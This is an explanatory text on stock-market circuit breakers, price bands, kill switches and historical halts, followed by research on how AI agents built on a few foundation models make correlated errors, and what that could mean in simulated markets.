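A market-wide halt stops trading in all US shares at once. *Stock market circuit breakers*, an SEC guide for investors, gives three thresholds, which depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

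The halts at 7 and 13 percent can each happen only once a day, according to an SEC notice. If the index falls 7 percent, recovers after the halt and then falls 7 percent again, trading continues.

Price bands apply to one security at a time. Under the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, nobody may trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5 percent on either side for most large companies and 10 percent for most smaller ones. If a large company's shares have averaged $40, they can trade only between $38 and $42. If the lowest offer drops to $38 and shares are still on sale at that price 15 seconds later, the exchange that lists the company pauses trading in them for five minutes.

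Because the average moves with the price, the bands stop sudden falls but can miss large falls that happen gradually. A share that loses 1 percent a minute stays only 3 or 4 percent below its recent average, so it can lose 45 percent in an hour without touching a 5 percent band.

Pre-trade checks examine an order before it reaches the market. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit. Brokers must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. If a customer has used $9.8 million of a $10 million limit, the broker's system should reject an order for another $500,000.

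A kill switch stops one participant or system. It usually cancels all of a firm's unfilled orders and blocks new ones, whereas a pre-trade check rejects individual orders. The firm, its broker or the exchange may operate the switch. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately. Using the switch protects the market from a faulty firm, but if the firm is a market maker, it also removes the firm's bids.

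### Why a halt might bring buyers back

Before his work on crowding, Stein made the case for trading halts with Bruce Greenwald in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991). They argued that bargain hunters stay out of a crash partly because they don't know what price they will pay.

An investor who thinks a share is worth $85 and sees a last price of $80 can normally buy at about $80, for an expected gain of $5. In a crash, the last price may be minutes old, and the order might fill at $72 or at $90. The average is still a good price, but the investor could now lose $5 and may decide to wait. When enough investors wait, prices swing more widely, which gives others more reason to wait. Setting a maximum price only partly solves this, because an order left standing in a falling market is most likely to fill just after more bad news.

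During a halt, the exchange can collect orders, publish the price at which they would balance and then carry out all the trades at one price. Investors know roughly what they will pay before they commit, and they have time to check whether any news explains the fall.

The argument for halts applies only if somebody thinks the shares have become too cheap. If investors have learned that companies are worth 10 percent less, a halt only delays the fall by 15 minutes, and it may do harm because people who need to sell can't.

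### Why a halt might speed up the fall

Investors who expect a halt may hurry to trade before it starts. Subrahmanyam showed in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) that this can make prices more volatile and the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect because the threshold seems to attract the price.

Suppose the index is down 6 percent and five funds each plan to sell $1 billion of shares, half in the morning and half in the afternoon, to give buyers time to appear. If every $1 billion of sales lowers the index by 0.2 percentage points, the morning sales would take the fall to 6.5 percent. But a fund that fears a halt at 7 percent will want to sell everything in the morning. If all five do so, their $5 billion of sales takes the fall to 7 percent and causes the halt they were trying to avoid.

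Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing reached a similar result in a different way in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. While the market is open, an optimist whose bet goes badly can sell in time to repay the loan. Nobody can sell during a halt, so optimists must repay their loans before it begins. They sell as the price approaches the threshold, when only pessimists will buy, and at a lower price. The threshold therefore causes deleveraging even though no lender has asked for repayment.

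In the basic version of this model, the market stays closed for the rest of the day. A real investor could carry a loan through a 15-minute halt much more safely, so the effect should be weaker near the 7 percent threshold than near one that closes the market for the day.

A magnet effect is hard to test for. Every fall that reaches 7 percent must first pass 6 percent, so the falls that cause halts will look as if the threshold pulled prices down even if it didn't. A good test needs to compare them with similar falls that had no halt ahead, and these are rare for a whole market.

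Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) studied single shares on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which then limited each share's daily move to 7 percent. Prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for the same effect near the lower limit was weak. If the magnet effect came mainly from panic, we would expect clearer evidence near the lower limit, though buyers who fear missing out may also rush. Hautsch and Horvath, in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), studied five-minute pauses on Nasdaq. The pauses gave traders time to think, as Greenwald and Stein had hoped, and helped them find a new price, but volatility and the gap between bids and offers rose afterwards.

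### China, New York and Seoul

China tried a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and kept it for four trading days. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first day of the rule, the index hit the 5 percent limit shortly after 1 p.m. and the 7 percent limit about six minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday it hit the first limit before 9:45 a.m. and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

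The speed of the second drop each day fits the magnet effect well. Investors coming out of the halt knew that a further drop of 2 percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day, and by Thursday they had seen it happen. China's securities regulator blamed a magnet effect when it explained the suspension.

Investors also had reasons to sell besides the breaker, since the currency was weakening and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index rose about 2 percent on Friday, the first day without the rule, but by the end of January it had lost about a fifth of its value. The breaker probably concentrated the selling into a few minutes but did not cause it.

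US markets reached the 7 percent threshold four times in March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread. Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?* lists only one earlier day with a market-wide halt, 27 October 1997.

| Day in March 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| Wednesday 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

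The index never fell 13 percent. Under China's rules, the New York market would have closed for the day on all four dates, including the 18th, when prices partly recovered before the close.

An industry working group later concluded that the halts had worked as intended, and it found no significant magnet effect. The group included the exchanges that run the halts, but the timing of the halts is a stronger reason for caution. As the table shows, three of the four began within six minutes of the opening, which left hardly any time for a rush to sell, so only the 18 March halt offers much of a test.

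South Korea has used circuit breakers much more recently. On 6 November 2026 its exchange used one for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The KOSPI, the main Korean index, had fallen more than 8 percent by 9:03 a.m., and trading stopped for 20 minutes.

The Korean exchange also has a narrower control, the "sidecar", which suspends only program trading for five minutes when KOSPI 200 futures have moved at least 5 percent in either direction for a minute. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counted 49 sidecars on the main market by late September, compared with 26 in all of 2008. A sidecar on 5 November (*KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, The Korea Times, 2026) did not prevent the full halt the next morning.

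A suspension of program trading on 29 July did not stop the fall either, and a full halt followed about an hour and a half later. Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026) reported that individuals had sold a net 1.37 trillion won of shares that day (about $943 million), while institutions and foreigners together were net buyers. If individuals were the main net sellers, suspending program trading may have stopped more buying than selling.

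Nobody knows how far Korean shares would have fallen without these controls, so their frequent use doesn't prove that they failed. It does show that the market can be just as likely to fall the next day, even after a halt ends in an orderly way. The KOSPI lost 10.84 percent on 28 July, the day before the July halt.

### 1,278 halts on one day

Price bands had their hardest test on Monday 24 August 2015, after Asian shares fell sharply. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the summary of a later SEC staff study of that day. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 opened at 9:30 a.m. down 5.2 percent, reached its low of 7.8 percent down by 9:35, and was back above its opening price by 9:40.

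Many smaller exchange-traded funds did far worse. These funds normally trade close to the value of the shares they own, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Traders need current share prices to do this, but by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), whose staff still opened many stocks partly by hand, had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 stocks.

A fund might own equal amounts of two stocks, both worth $50 on Friday. On Monday one trades at $45, and the other hasn't opened. Each fund share represents $47.50 of assets if the unopened stock is still worth $50, but $45 if it has fallen as far as the other. A cautious trader might bid $44, and a more frightened one would not bid at all. The SEC staff found that standing orders near the current price for exchange-traded products were more than 90 percent below normal in the opening minutes.

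The falls triggered the price bands. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, while four out of five exchange-traded products had none. Each halt took away another current price that traders could have used to value something else.

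The halts also slowed the recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, points out that 60 percent of them came while prices were rising from their lows. At the time, the bands were twice as wide just after the opening, so a fund with a normal band of 10 percent could fall from $50 to $40 in one step. Once the band narrowed, the fund needed three steps to recover, to $44, $48.40 and then $50, and each could involve another pause. A comment letter to the SEC complained of this but also credited the bands with preventing many trades at absurd prices.

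A five-minute halt was often too short. ICI, the fund industry's trade association, noted that some halts began within a minute of trading starting or restarting. The auctions that reopen trading are useful only if buyers take part, but according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, Eric Noll, head of the brokerage Convergex, said market makers often stayed out of them.

Late openings can't explain everything, because a large fund that owned only Nasdaq stocks also fell sharply, even though all of those stocks had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of liquidity. In their account, a lack of buyers led to the halts, which then gave buyers another reason to stay away.

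### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. That code originally had a counter that stopped it when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the code. In July 2012 the firm installed new software that reused the old code's activation signal. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

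Seven servers handled the orders correctly on 1 August. The eighth received the signal, ran the old code and kept sending orders because it received no notice that they were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion in long positions and $3.15 billion in short positions, and lost more than $460 million.

From about 8 a.m. an internal system sent 97 emails that named the old code, but Knight had not set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, which they would have passed in about a second at that morning's average pace. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders, and the firm's main monitoring screen relied on a person to notice the problem.

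The staff suspected the new software, so they then removed it from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse, because those servers began running the old code as well.

If the losses grew in step with the positions, an automatic control that disconnected the router once positions reached $100 million would have acted after about 40 seconds and limited the loss to roughly $7 million. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking both such a control and clear instructions on when staff should disconnect a faulty system. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in the case, its first under the market access rule.

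A market-wide halt could not have helped, because Knight's purchases and sales largely cancelled out in any index. But in 37 individual stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. Price bands, which US exchanges introduced the following year, might have interrupted some of these moves, but the router would still have been connected after each pause.

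### Choosing thresholds, and who restarts

The distance between thresholds matters as much as their level. In China, after the market reopened from a 5 percent fall, a further drop of only 2.1 percent closed it for the day. In the United States, the market must drop a further 6.5 percent after the first halt to trigger the second, which is also temporary.

The New York Stock Exchange had learned this in 1997, when its thresholds were fixed numbers of points on the Dow. On 27 October that year, the Dow fell 350 points and trading stopped for half an hour. About 25 minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 550 points and trading ended for the day. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers' for Stock Trading* reported the next spring that exchanges were widening the thresholds because early halts might "spark panic selling". By then the Dow had risen so far that 350 points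 was less than 4 percent. Exchanges now set the thresholds as percentages and recalculate them every day.

Some thresholds were set in a hurry after the flash crash. *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (Jarkowski, 2023), a proposal from the exchanges, says they had no opportunity then to study properly which funds should get wide bands. The less-traded funds with 10 percent bands later turned out to fluctuate slightly less, on average, than the large companies with 5 percent bands.

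A threshold also needs a reliable measurement. On 24 August 2015 the official S&P 500 fell only 5.2 percent at its lowest, so the market-wide breaker never tripped. But the official index used Friday's closing price for every NYSE stock that hadn't opened yet. At the prices people were paying, the shares in the index had fallen about 8 percent, enough for a halt. It's unclear whether a halt would have helped, since prices had begun to recover within ten minutes.

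Coordinating halts across venues matters because investors who can't trade in one may trade in another. In Subrahmanyam's model, traders move to a second market as the main one nears its threshold, and volatility rises there as a result. US market-wide halts therefore cover shares on every exchange and the related futures and options. But they can't cover everything an investor owns. A fund that can't sell its American shares may sell Japanese ones instead.

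Most of these controls act automatically, which makes them fast and hard to influence, but also lets traders anticipate them. The rules for overnight trading, which major US exchanges planned to start on 6 December 2026, leave more to judgement. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets 20 percent price bands for most shares between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The listing exchange may decide to halt a company's shares, for example if orders keep arriving outside the band, but reaching a band doesn't automatically pause trading.

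A share halted in this way can't reopen until the overnight session has ended because, according to the SEC, more buyers and sellers are likely to be present by then. The delay avoids the hurried restarts of August 2015 but leaves some investors unable to trade for hours.

### Positions and debts after a halt

In the earlier example, funds with leverage of 5 had to sell $2 billion of shares after a 1 percent fall, and their selling deepened the fall to 1.67 percent. A 15-minute halt doesn't change the funds' holdings or debts, so they still have to sell $2 billion of shares when trading resumes. If the halt attracts enough buyers to halve the price impact, g drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and the total fall is 1.25 percent. If it attracts no buyers, the fall still reaches 1.67 percent, but 15 minutes later.

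Lenders can issue margin calls while an exchange has halted trading. A borrower who receives one can't sell the halted shares, so they must find cash or sell something else. This is more likely to happen in a long halt than a short one.

These controls would have done little for the quantitative funds of August 2007. The S&P 500 never fell as much as 3 percent in a day that week, so it would not have triggered a market-wide halt. Price bands might have paused trading in a few stocks, such as Radian. Pre-trade checks and kill switches would not have stopped the funds' orders, because the orders were intentional and the funds could pay for them.

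Even halts that worked smoothly did not end the selling by themselves. After the four halts of March 2020, US shares kept falling until the 23rd. That day the Federal Reserve promised to buy government bonds and mortgage securities in whatever amounts were needed, which gave investors who had to raise cash a buyer for some of what they owned. Congress was also close to agreeing on a large relief package, so the Fed may not have caused the recovery alone.

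## How alike agents built on a few models are

In August 2007, quantitative funds hurt one another because they owned the same stocks. AI agents could hurt one another by making the same decisions. The first premise of this argument is that agents built on a few foundation models tend to make the same decisions and share mistakes. Researchers have compared hundreds of models and found that even those from rival companies share far more mistakes than chance would produce. But most of the tests compare answers to set questions, and agents working in businesses may differ more.

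### What two agents can have in common

| What they share | Example | Why they may still act differently |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two shops' agents run on the same version of GPT | The shops supply different instructions, tools and data |
| Provider | One agent runs on a large Claude model, the other on a small one | The models differ in ability |
| Training data | Two companies train models on many of the same web pages | Each company then refines its model in its own way |
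| Prompt | Agents from rival providers receive the same question | Their models differ |
| Answer | Both agents recommend selling the same share | One client sells today, the other next week |

Agents affect others only through their answers and the actions that follow from them. A shared model, provider, training set or prompt is a reason to expect similar answers, but it doesn't prove that the answers will be similar.

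Agents' errors are correlated when the agents are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. If two agents are each wrong in 10 percent of cases and their errors are independent, their correlation, ρ, is 0 and both are wrong in 1 percent of cases. When ρ is 0.48, both are wrong in about 5.3 percent of cases, and when it is 1, they are always wrong together. Two agents can still be wrong in different ways on the same case. If one buys by mistake and the other sells by mistake, their orders cancel out.

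### Why firms choose the same model

Firms may choose the same model because it is the best available. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can leave the firms worse off as a group, even if the model never breaks down. In the paper's basic setup, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking of candidates. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter.

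Suppose one candidate is outstanding and all the others are equally ordinary. Each recruiter independently has a 50 percent chance of identifying her, and the algorithm has a 70 percent chance. If both firms identify her, the one that hires first gets her.

| Methods used | Chance that Firm A hires her | Chance that Firm B hires her | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
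| A uses the algorithm, B a recruiter | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35 percent chance instead of 37.5 percent, because a shared algorithm gives them only one chance to identify the candidate, rather than the two they would have with separate recruiters.

This loss occurs only if the algorithm is somewhat better than the recruiters, but not much better. If the algorithm's accuracy is below about 67 percent, at least one firm would keep its recruiter. If it is above 75 percent, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

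The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are mostly small. With three firms and four candidates rated from 0 to 1 in quality, the average hire is worth 0.551 when the firms share an algorithm and 0.552 when they don't. In another example, sharing lowers the total value of the hires by about 4 percent. Under one standard way of modelling errors in rankings, sharing does no harm.

Later work on hiring has been fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in one such market and concludes that the risk there isn't grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system can combine several algorithms. In its simulations, firms that all shared such a system hired slightly better people than firms that each used a different algorithm.

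In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. When 20 firms used different models and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had picked at random. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable. In a further simulation of job offers, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models. These were more alike than models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy made up for the lost variety.

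None of these hiring models includes feedback, so we can infer little about markets from their small losses. When many funds sell the same share, it loses value for all of them, whereas a candidate is worth as much as before when two firms want to hire them.

### How many independent agents there are

Suppose N agents make errors that each have a variance of σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error combines N individual variances with N(N − 1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair, and divides the total by N²:

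variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For n independent agents, it would be σ²/n. The effective number of independent agents is the n that makes the two equal:

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ and stops there.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.1 |
| Limit | 100 | 10 | 2.1 |

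Even a weak correlation matters in a large population. In the earlier example, 10,000 traders who tossed coins typically moved the price by 2 cents. With a correlation of only 0.01 between their choices, they would typically move it by 20 cents, as much as 100 independent traders would if each traded 100 times as much.

The effective number measures how much an average varies, not how often every agent fails at once. Suppose 100 agents are each wrong in 10 percent of cases, with a correlation of 0.48 between their errors. The effective number is 2.1, however the correlation arises. If the agents all follow one common judgement in 48 percent of cases and judge separately in the rest, all 100 are wrong together in 4.8 percent of cases. If each agent separately follows the common judgement 69 percent of the time, all 100 are almost never wrong together, but about 72 of them are in a tenth of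 cases.

Language models sometimes fail together much more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models. On mathematics, programming and science questions without listed answers, every model failed 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations implied. When the same science questions were multiple choice, the models almost never all got one wrong.

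### Seven models and 64 trading scenarios

The figure of 0.48 comes from an experiment by Ross and colleagues. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model responded to each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its responses. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value, then calculated how strongly the remaining trading was correlated for each of the 21 pairs of models.

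Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated on both capability scores Ross and colleagues used. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.39 with one score and 0.28 with the other). The remaining part of a single model's trading had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over any number of models couldn't reduce this below 0.010, roughly 48% of the single-model figure, a limit Ross and colleagues call a risk floor.

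The sample is small, and each model belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so one odd model can affect six results. The true uncertainty is therefore probably greater than the p-values imply. The result on providers is weaker still. An appendix lists eight models rather than seven, two from each of four companies, and any seven of those contain only three pairs from the same company, which could easily be too few to reveal a real difference. Most of the models were also small and cheap.

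There are two reasons to expect the mistakes of individual agents to be less correlated. Averaging five responses removes much of the randomness that would make single agents differ. And what remained after the adjustment included the models' responses to trends and analysts' views, some of which may have been sensible rather than mistaken.

### Unequal providers and different clients

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* extends the formula to providers of unequal size and clients in different situations. It starts from H, the chance that two randomly chosen clients have agents from the same provider. Two agents from one provider are assumed to share exactly the same model-based view, while those from different providers have a correlation of 0.48. The average correlation between model-based views is therefore

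C = H + 0.48 × (1 − H)

Part of each agent's view, h, reflects the client's personal situation and is independent of everyone else's. With many clients, this gives

effective number = 1 / [(1 − h) × C]

With h at 0.4, the results are:

| Providers | H | Effective number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| Business customers | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| A great many equal providers | 0 | 3.5 |

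The consumer figure for H comes from StatCounter's usage data for September 2026, in which one provider had 80.5 percent of chatbot use. The business figure comes from a 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that three providers received 88 percent of spending. Neither figure measures investment agents. The correlation comes from the small experiment by Ross and colleagues.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* gives no source for its value of h, although h matters more than the number of providers. At consumer concentration, the effective number is 1.5 if h is 0.2 and about 12 if h is 0.9. The paper's simulations cover that range. The assumption about agents from one provider is also doubtful, because a provider usually offers several models. If one provider served every client through three equally popular models, and these differed as much as rivals' models do, the effective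 number would be about 2.6, compared with 1.7 for a single model.

### The same wrong answers

Larger studies have measured shared mistakes directly. Kim and colleagues used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models) and one run by the AI company Hugging Face (349 models). Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

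| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of choosing the same wrong answer | 60% | 42% |
| Rate if models chose among wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if one company made both models | 2 points | 7 points |
| Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate | 14 points | 5 points |

With so many models, a shared provider makes a detectable difference, but models from different companies are still much more alike than expected by chance. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, so a customer who bought both for variety would have got almost none. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

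Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably converge on them too. Errors in the answer key may also make accurate models look more alike than they are, because two models that both give the right answer are then counted as sharing a mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a related problem, which is that accurate models agree often just because they are both right. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

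similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions would agree on about 81 percent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90 percent, their similarity is about 0.46. Two models that are right only half the time would agree on 33 percent by chance, so the same 90 percent agreement gives them a similarity of 0.85. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.)

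Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. But this measure, too, treats all wrong answers to a question as equally likely.

Shared mistakes also make models unreliable judges of one another. In the same study, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 percent of a Llama model's. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 percent to the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent.

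Taking the majority answer from several models can be less accurate than asking the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, against 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but was often outvoted.

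In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven companies. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. 100 people had already labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human one. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

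In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the effective number fell to 1.93.

Unlike most of the others, this study also compares the models with people. Across three sets of questions, Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, and the nine models between 2.2 and 2.5. The comparison may favour people, because the most common human answer counted as correct even when the sentences were ambiguous. But on the 179 clearest pairs, where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the models were still worth only 2.67 independent judges.

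### Requests with no right answer

Many agents write, plan or suggest ideas, and multiple-choice tests reveal little about such work. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They used software to convert each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with identical responses scoring 1. Responses from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses.

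Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that responses to the same request will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. For example, a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief are both short sentences about time. They found that two responses that answered the same request with different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7, close to the bottom of the range in Jiang and colleagues' results.

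This criticism accounts for only part of the effect. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, but the pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the responses included a river.

People also like that metaphor, and neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from paid participants online but stopped because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

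### Different instructions, tools and data

In nearly all of these experiments, every model received the same question in the same words. Businesses give their agents different instructions, tools and data, and if these determine most of what the agents do, sharing a model matters much less.

Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' responses more random, and the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. These results show that the similarity didn't depend on one particular prompt. But all nine models received each change together, so the available tests don't show how alike the models would be if each had a different prompt.

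Schaeffer and colleagues also reworded the prompt in the same way for all their models. The most effective requests for unusual metaphors reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48 to about 34 percent, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. Instructions can evidently change how concentrated the answers are, but it is unknown whether ordinary business instructions do.

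Tools can make agents more or less alike. A private customer database gives an agent information that others lack, whereas a popular search engine may send thousands of agents to the same article. In their theory, Ross and colleagues distinguish similarity that comes from the models from similarity that comes from shared information or circumstances. Mixing models from different families reduces only the first. The five hundred cafés in the earlier example had agents from several providers, but all the agents reacted to the same false report.

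Private data make agents differ most when their owners' situations differ, and in a crisis those situations may become alike. On a normal day some cafés are running low on coffee and others have plenty. During a shortage they all run low, and each agent's private data then support the same decision. Even when personal circumstances stay independent and account for 90 percent of each agent's view, the extended formula gives only about 12 independent agents for a million clients at consumer concentration.

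Kim and colleagues counted only wrong answers, so agreement on correct answers can't account for their results. A measure that counts all agreement as a danger is open to the fair objection that agreeing on the right answer is not a fault. Two good accountants, for example, should arrive at the same tax bill.

A decision can also be right for each agent but harmful when all of them make it, as with the cafés' coffee orders. This happens only where agents depend on something limited, such as a wholesaler's stock or the number of buyers in a market.

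## Similar AI agents in simulated markets

In a stock market, similar agents could deepen a fall by selling together or end it by buying together. Real markets offer little evidence either way, so researchers have turned to simulated ones.

### What agents do in finance today

AI agents have done little trading on their own so far. The Bank of England reported in June 2026 that financial firms used them mostly for research and other low-risk tasks, and traders described similar uses in November.

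*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62 percent said they used AI tools for investment decisions, though only 22 percent used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. Someone who reads an AI summary and then decides whether to sell acts more slowly than an agent that can sell by itself, and may disagree with the summary.

According to Danielsson's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the departments that manage banks' cash are already among the largest users of AI in banking. These departments help decide whether a bank keeps lending in a crisis or hoards its money.

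Outsiders can't learn much about similar AI trading agents from market data, because no public record shows which traders use which algorithms. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) gives this as a reason to rely on simulations.

### A game about following the crowd

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models play a trading game. They could compare the models with 32 finance professionals in London who had played the same game for a 2009 study by Cipriani and Guarino.

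In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders act one at a time. Each sees what earlier traders did and gets a private hint about the asset's value. The hint is right 70 percent of the time. A market maker raises the price after each purchase and lowers it after each sale. A trader herds if it would follow the majority of earlier trades regardless of its hint.

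Herding is profitable only if the price adjusts slowly to earlier trades. In the "known news" version, the market maker knows that every trader has a hint, so it raises the price to 84 after two purchases. A trader with a bad hint who takes those purchases into account should value the asset at 70 and sell. In the "uncertain news" version, the market maker thinks that traders probably have no hints, so two purchases raise the price only to about 58. A trader with a bad hint should value the asset at about 69 and buy despite the hint.

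Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results. The table shows how often players made each kind of decision.

| Decision | Professionals, known news | AI agents, known news | Professionals, uncertain news | AI agents, uncertain news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow either hint | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one hint, stay out on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
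| Trade the same way whatever the hint | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Stay out whatever the hint | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |
| Do the opposite of the hint | 3% | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |

The agents never herded in either version. When they ignored their hints, they always traded against the majority. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI could lead to fewer price bubbles.

However, the agents' independence came largely from a mistake. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset from the hint alone, at 70 or 30, and ignored what earlier trades revealed. One agent with a bad hint bought at 15.52 because it put the value at 30, although the last four traders had sold. In the uncertain-news version, herding would have been the better choice in 37 percent of decisions, but the agents did not herd in any of them.

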